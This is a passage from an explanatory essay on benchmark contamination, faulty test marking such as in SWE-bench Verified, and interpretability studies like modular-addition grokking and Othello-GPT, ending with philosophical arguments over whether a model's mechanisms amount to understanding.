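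Such a result depends on the assumption that the published order is arbitrary. If a test starts with easy questions or groups them by topic, a model may give that order a higher probability without having been trained on it. Oren and colleagues ask test makers to shuffle their questions before publishing them and to say that they have done so. The tester also needs access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't reveal.

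The test can't detect a model that was trained on the questions in a different order or wording. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that many detection methods weakened after a model was trained to reason before answering, as newer models are. They also found that most methods did little better than guessing when a developer had trained a finished reasoning model on the test. Finding no trace of a test in a model is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

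### Questions that are new only in their wording

A model can also benefit if its training data contains questions that closely resemble test questions without copying them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such questions in the published training data of Olmo 3, using a 1% sample of the text from the main stage of training and all the data from later stages. A program turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. A language model then judged whether the closest matches set the same task as a test question.

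They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, which runs programming contests. They then tried standard filters, including ones that OpenAI, Anthropic and Olmo's developers described, but none removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

The 100% and 76% figures shouldn't count as rates of cheating. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The training data contained a different program that did the same thing. Programmers often need such a function, and nobody would accuse a student of cheating for practising it from a textbook.

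Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both those problems and the other half, which it hadn't seen. It didn't improve on a separate set of detective puzzles. The researchers estimate that about 4 in 10,000 items in real training data closely match a test question. When they mixed in reworded problems at that rate, scores on unseen MuSR problems still rose by 10 to 11 points.

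The model had apparently learnt something, perhaps a shortcut, that worked throughout one test but not beyond it. The comparison with the detective puzzles is weak, though. Olmo 3 got only 28% of them right, when guessing would have got about 24%, so they may have been too hard for any improvement to show. The experiment still shows that keeping some questions out of the training data isn't enough if the model practises on others from the same test.

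### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, turned out to have both leaked questions and faulty marking. It contains 500 problems from 12 public programming projects, each describing a fault that was reported and later fixed. The model has to change the code, and automatic checks that it can't see test whether the fault has gone. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped choose the problems, with three reviewing each one.

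OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the test. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the checks rejected correct solutions because they required the code to be written in a particular way. One problem's checks required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the checks tested for something that wasn't in the problem description.

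The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole test, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model found difficult, and faulty ones were bound to be common among them. The audit found 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the 500, and there may be more among the problems nobody audited. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and it now labels the test "Flawed".

Faulty checks can expose contamination by accident. If a problem doesn't mention a name that the checks require, a model that supplies the name must have got it from somewhere else. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company thought almost impossible. One required the setting `edit_only`, which the problem didn't mention. In its reasoning, the model wrote that this setting had probably appeared in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. It may have learnt this from the software's public release notes, as a human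 programmer might have, rather than from the test. Either way, its success is little evidence that it could have designed the fix.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 rounds, trying to get them to reveal what they remembered. Google's Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's reference number and produced details of the problem's description and the original fix. Claude Opus 4.5 recited a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 received a hint that the program "shouldn't make a database query when username is None" and wrote the exact fix. Part of that fix follows from the hint, but the fix also dealt with a missing password, which the hint didn't mention.

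These examples show that all three models had seen some of the material. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model could recite, so nobody can use the audit to correct the models' scores. The examples also don't show that the models can't program, because a model that has seen the solution to a problem might have been able to solve it anyway.

Epoch AI guards against a different leak when it runs the test. The projects' records include the human fixes, so Epoch AI deletes every record made after the original report and blocks internet access. A model can't look up the answer during the test, but it can still reproduce one from its training data.

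OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later audited that test too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A test can therefore be fairly free of contamination and still be a poor measure.

### Secret and regularly renewed tests

Test makers can avoid publishing their questions. OpenAI gives the example of GDPval, for which professionals write tasks in private and trained reviewers mark the answers. OpenAI says this takes a lot of resources.

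Secrecy depends on everyone who handles the questions, including the people who write them, mark the answers and run the test. It usually depends on the developer too, because unless testers can run the model on their own computers, they have to send every question to the developer's servers and trust the company not to keep it for training. An agreement may forbid the company from doing so, but a breach would be hard for outsiders to detect. With an open-weight model, testers can keep the questions on a computer with no internet connection.

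The public also has to trust the tester. Engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public, but similar faults in a secret test might go unnoticed for years. A tester can reduce this problem by publishing a digital fingerprint of the question file before the test, and the file itself after retiring the test. Anyone can then look for mistakes and check that the questions didn't change. This is especially useful when a company has helped pay for a test that its own model takes.

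Another solution is to renew the test regularly with questions that people wrote after the model's training ended. Suppose a model gets 80% of older questions right and only 50% of newer ones. It may have memorised some of the older ones, or the newer ones may be harder. A second model whose training ended late enough to cover both sets can help separate these explanations. If it does equally well on both, the first model probably benefited from having seen the older questions. If it also does worse on the newer set, the newer questions are probably harder.

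Replacing old questions with new ones doesn't help if only the wording is new, so test writers also have to change what the questions require. ARC-AGI-3 was an attempt to do this.

### From stored sums to a method

Even a perfect search of the training data would show only that an answer wasn't there, not how the model produced it. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to learn this by working out what the numbers inside a network do.

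Beckmann and Queloz describe an early success from 2023, when Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a very small network to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock. When a total reaches 113, it starts again from 0, so 55 + 71 is 126 − 113, or 13. Nanda's team gave the network the answers to some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, but no rules.

The network first memorised its training sums. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on unseen sums rose suddenly to nearly 100%, a change known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that by then the network was adding angles. It represented each number as a turn around a circle with 113 steps. A turn of 55 steps followed by one of 71 goes past the starting point and ends at step 13, so the network never has to subtract 113.

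It then chooses an answer by scoring all 113 candidates. A candidate c gets a high score if it is close to the final position, which the network measures with a cosine:

score of c = cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) / 113).

Here k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores almost as well as the correct answer, 13. A larger k separates neighbouring numbers better but gives high scores to some distant ones. The network therefore combined five values of k. The table shows how this works with two values, chosen for illustration.

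| Candidate for 55 + 71 | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

(The scores are rounded. Only those for 13 are exactly 1.)

To see how the network had learned this method, the researchers switched off the angle-adding parts at different stages of training and measured how well the rest did. They also switched off the rest and tested the angle-adding parts alone. The general method had grown gradually while the network was still relying on memorised sums, and the sudden improvement came as training removed those sums. This happened only when the training penalised large internal numbers, which favours a compact method over a long list of memorised sums.

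Testing the network on unseen sums would have been enough to show that it no longer relied on stored answers. Looking inside also showed that it had part of a general method while it still scored as though it had none. It also explained why the method works for all 12,769 sums, whereas a tester who tried only some of them would have had to infer that it works for the rest. But the network has at most a small part of the concept of addition, like the person who memorised Levesque's pamphlet.

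### A board that nobody showed the model

A more surprising example from the same early period is a model called Othello-GPT. Othello is a game on a board of 64 squares in which players trap each other's discs and flip them to their own colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the model to predict moves from lists of earlier ones, such as "E3, D3, C5", without giving it the board or the rules. It learnt to predict legal moves almost without error, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had kept out of its training. That opening accounted for about a quarter of all possible games.

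A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what is on each square. To find out whether the model tracked the board, the researchers used probes. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict something, such as the colour of the disc on D6, from a model's internal numbers. Simple probes did badly, but more complex ones were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. Nanda and colleagues later showed that simple probes also worked if they were trained to predict "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", because the model represented each disc as belonging to either the player about to move or the opponent.

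Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. An expert might be able to tell from a pupil's handwriting that she is left-handed, but that has nothing to do with how she found the factors of 91. Similarly, a probe may pick up something that plays no part in the model's answer. A powerful probe may even calculate the board itself from a record of the moves. Li and colleagues found a related problem when they looked for the layout of the board in their probes. Traces of it appeared, though much fainter and more jumbled, even in probes trained on randomly scrambled lists of moves instead of the model's internal numbers.

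To show that Othello-GPT used its internal board, the researchers altered the model's internal numbers so that the probe read a black disc as white, but left the list of moves unchanged. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is much better evidence than the probes alone, because altering the numbers changed the predictions just as a change to the board should.

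Near the end of a game, the model seemed to rely less on its representation of the board and more on simpler rules. Later work found many local rules in the model, including some that favoured edge squares late in the game because moves there are common then. Othello is also a small, closed world, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text keeps track of the world in the same way.

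### Looking inside large models

Researchers have since applied these methods to much larger models. In 2024, a team at Anthropic found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and for pictures of it. When they raised its activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This shows that the pattern can affect what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence of what the pattern does in normal use, because its activity would never get that high by itself. Smaller changes, like flipping one disc in Othello-GPT, are more informative about normal use.

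Work from 2025 has traced how large models produce particular answers, and it often finds that a model uses several methods at once. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one part of the model estimates that the total is about 92, another computes that it ends in 95, and a third computes that it ends in 5. These results combine to give 95. The model neither looks up the total in a table nor uses the method children learn at school. Whether its method would work for every pair of numbers depends on how reliable each part is, so a few correct sums are weaker evidence that it can add any two numbers than they would be for a pupil who carries digits.

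A model can also have a sound method that other processes override. Researchers found a mechanism in one model for judging whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises, whatever the subject. But other parts of the model reacted to whether the statements were plausible, so it was less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than one that all apples are fruits. The model seems to have had a sound method but not always followed it, like the models that could state the rule of a ConceptARC puzzle but failed to draw the grid.

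Another 2025 study comes closer to a general check for memorised answers. Jack Merullo and colleagues separated the parts of a model that matter for many different inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the second group suppressed the model's ability to recite training text and answer factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a supplied text. A tester could ask a question before and after such a removal. If the model could no longer answer, it had probably relied on memory. This wouldn't be conclusive, because answers reached by reasoning often need remembered facts too. For example, a model needs some facts about whales to work out whether they are mammals.

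*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews these methods and notes that they rest on different assumptions and produce different kinds of explanation. Some recent ones translate a model's internal states into sentences. These are easy to read but can be plausible and wrong, so a tester should check them by changing the internal state and seeing whether the answer changes as the sentence predicts. The review also reports doubts about whether every meaningful calculation in a model can be accurately described in human language. If some can't, failing to find a recognisable method would not show that the model lacks one.

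Outsiders can use most of these methods only on models whose internal numbers are public. For the leading commercial models, outsiders depend on what the companies choose to study and publish, as they do for training data.

### Is the right mechanism enough?

Beckmann and Queloz argue that such findings can justify saying that a model understands, and they distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, as Claude did with the bridge. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it also represents facts and tracks changes, as Othello-GPT did with the board. It has principled understanding if it replaces many separate facts with one rule that explains them, as the small network did with its sums.

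A pocket calculator is a difficult case for the highest level. It contains a circuit that adds correctly by a general rule, yet few people would say it understands addition. One possible reply is that engineers gave the calculator its rule, while the network learnt its rule in training. Beckmann and Queloz cite a theory on which a part of a model represents something because training selected it for that purpose. But if someone copied the network's numbers into a new machine, the copy would do the same calculations without having learnt anything. Philosophers who think meaning depends on history can accept that the original and the copy differ, but those who think only present abilities matter will find this strange.

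Under the working definition, a simpler reason to doubt that the calculator understands addition is that all it can do is add. The same is true of the small network. On this view, finding one good mechanism doesn't establish understanding, because a concept involves many connected abilities, and each may depend on a different part of the model.

Others would not accept any mechanism of this kind. Searle could say that adding angles is another way of handling symbols by rule, and that the man in the Chinese room could do it with a table of cosines. Harnad could object that nothing connects the network's numbers to countable things in the world. Ned Block's machine, which answers from stored replies, shows why many philosophers think it matters how a system works. But someone can agree that a stored list is the wrong mechanism without agreeing that a compact rule is enough.

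Beckmann and Queloz also see a problem in a model's mixture of methods. They compare a large model to a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone. People use rules of thumb too, but they can notice when two of their methods disagree and look for a principle that resolves the disagreement. In their view, language models seem to do this much less, so even a model that contains a good method may not deserve the trust people give to someone who understands.

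Newer models that work through a problem in writing before answering can sometimes catch such a conflict. For example, a model might check a sum by a second method and correct it. This meets the objection only if the check changes what the model does next. A tester could insert a mistake into the model's written working and see whether the model finds the mistake, carries it through to the answer, or reaches the right answer without using the working.
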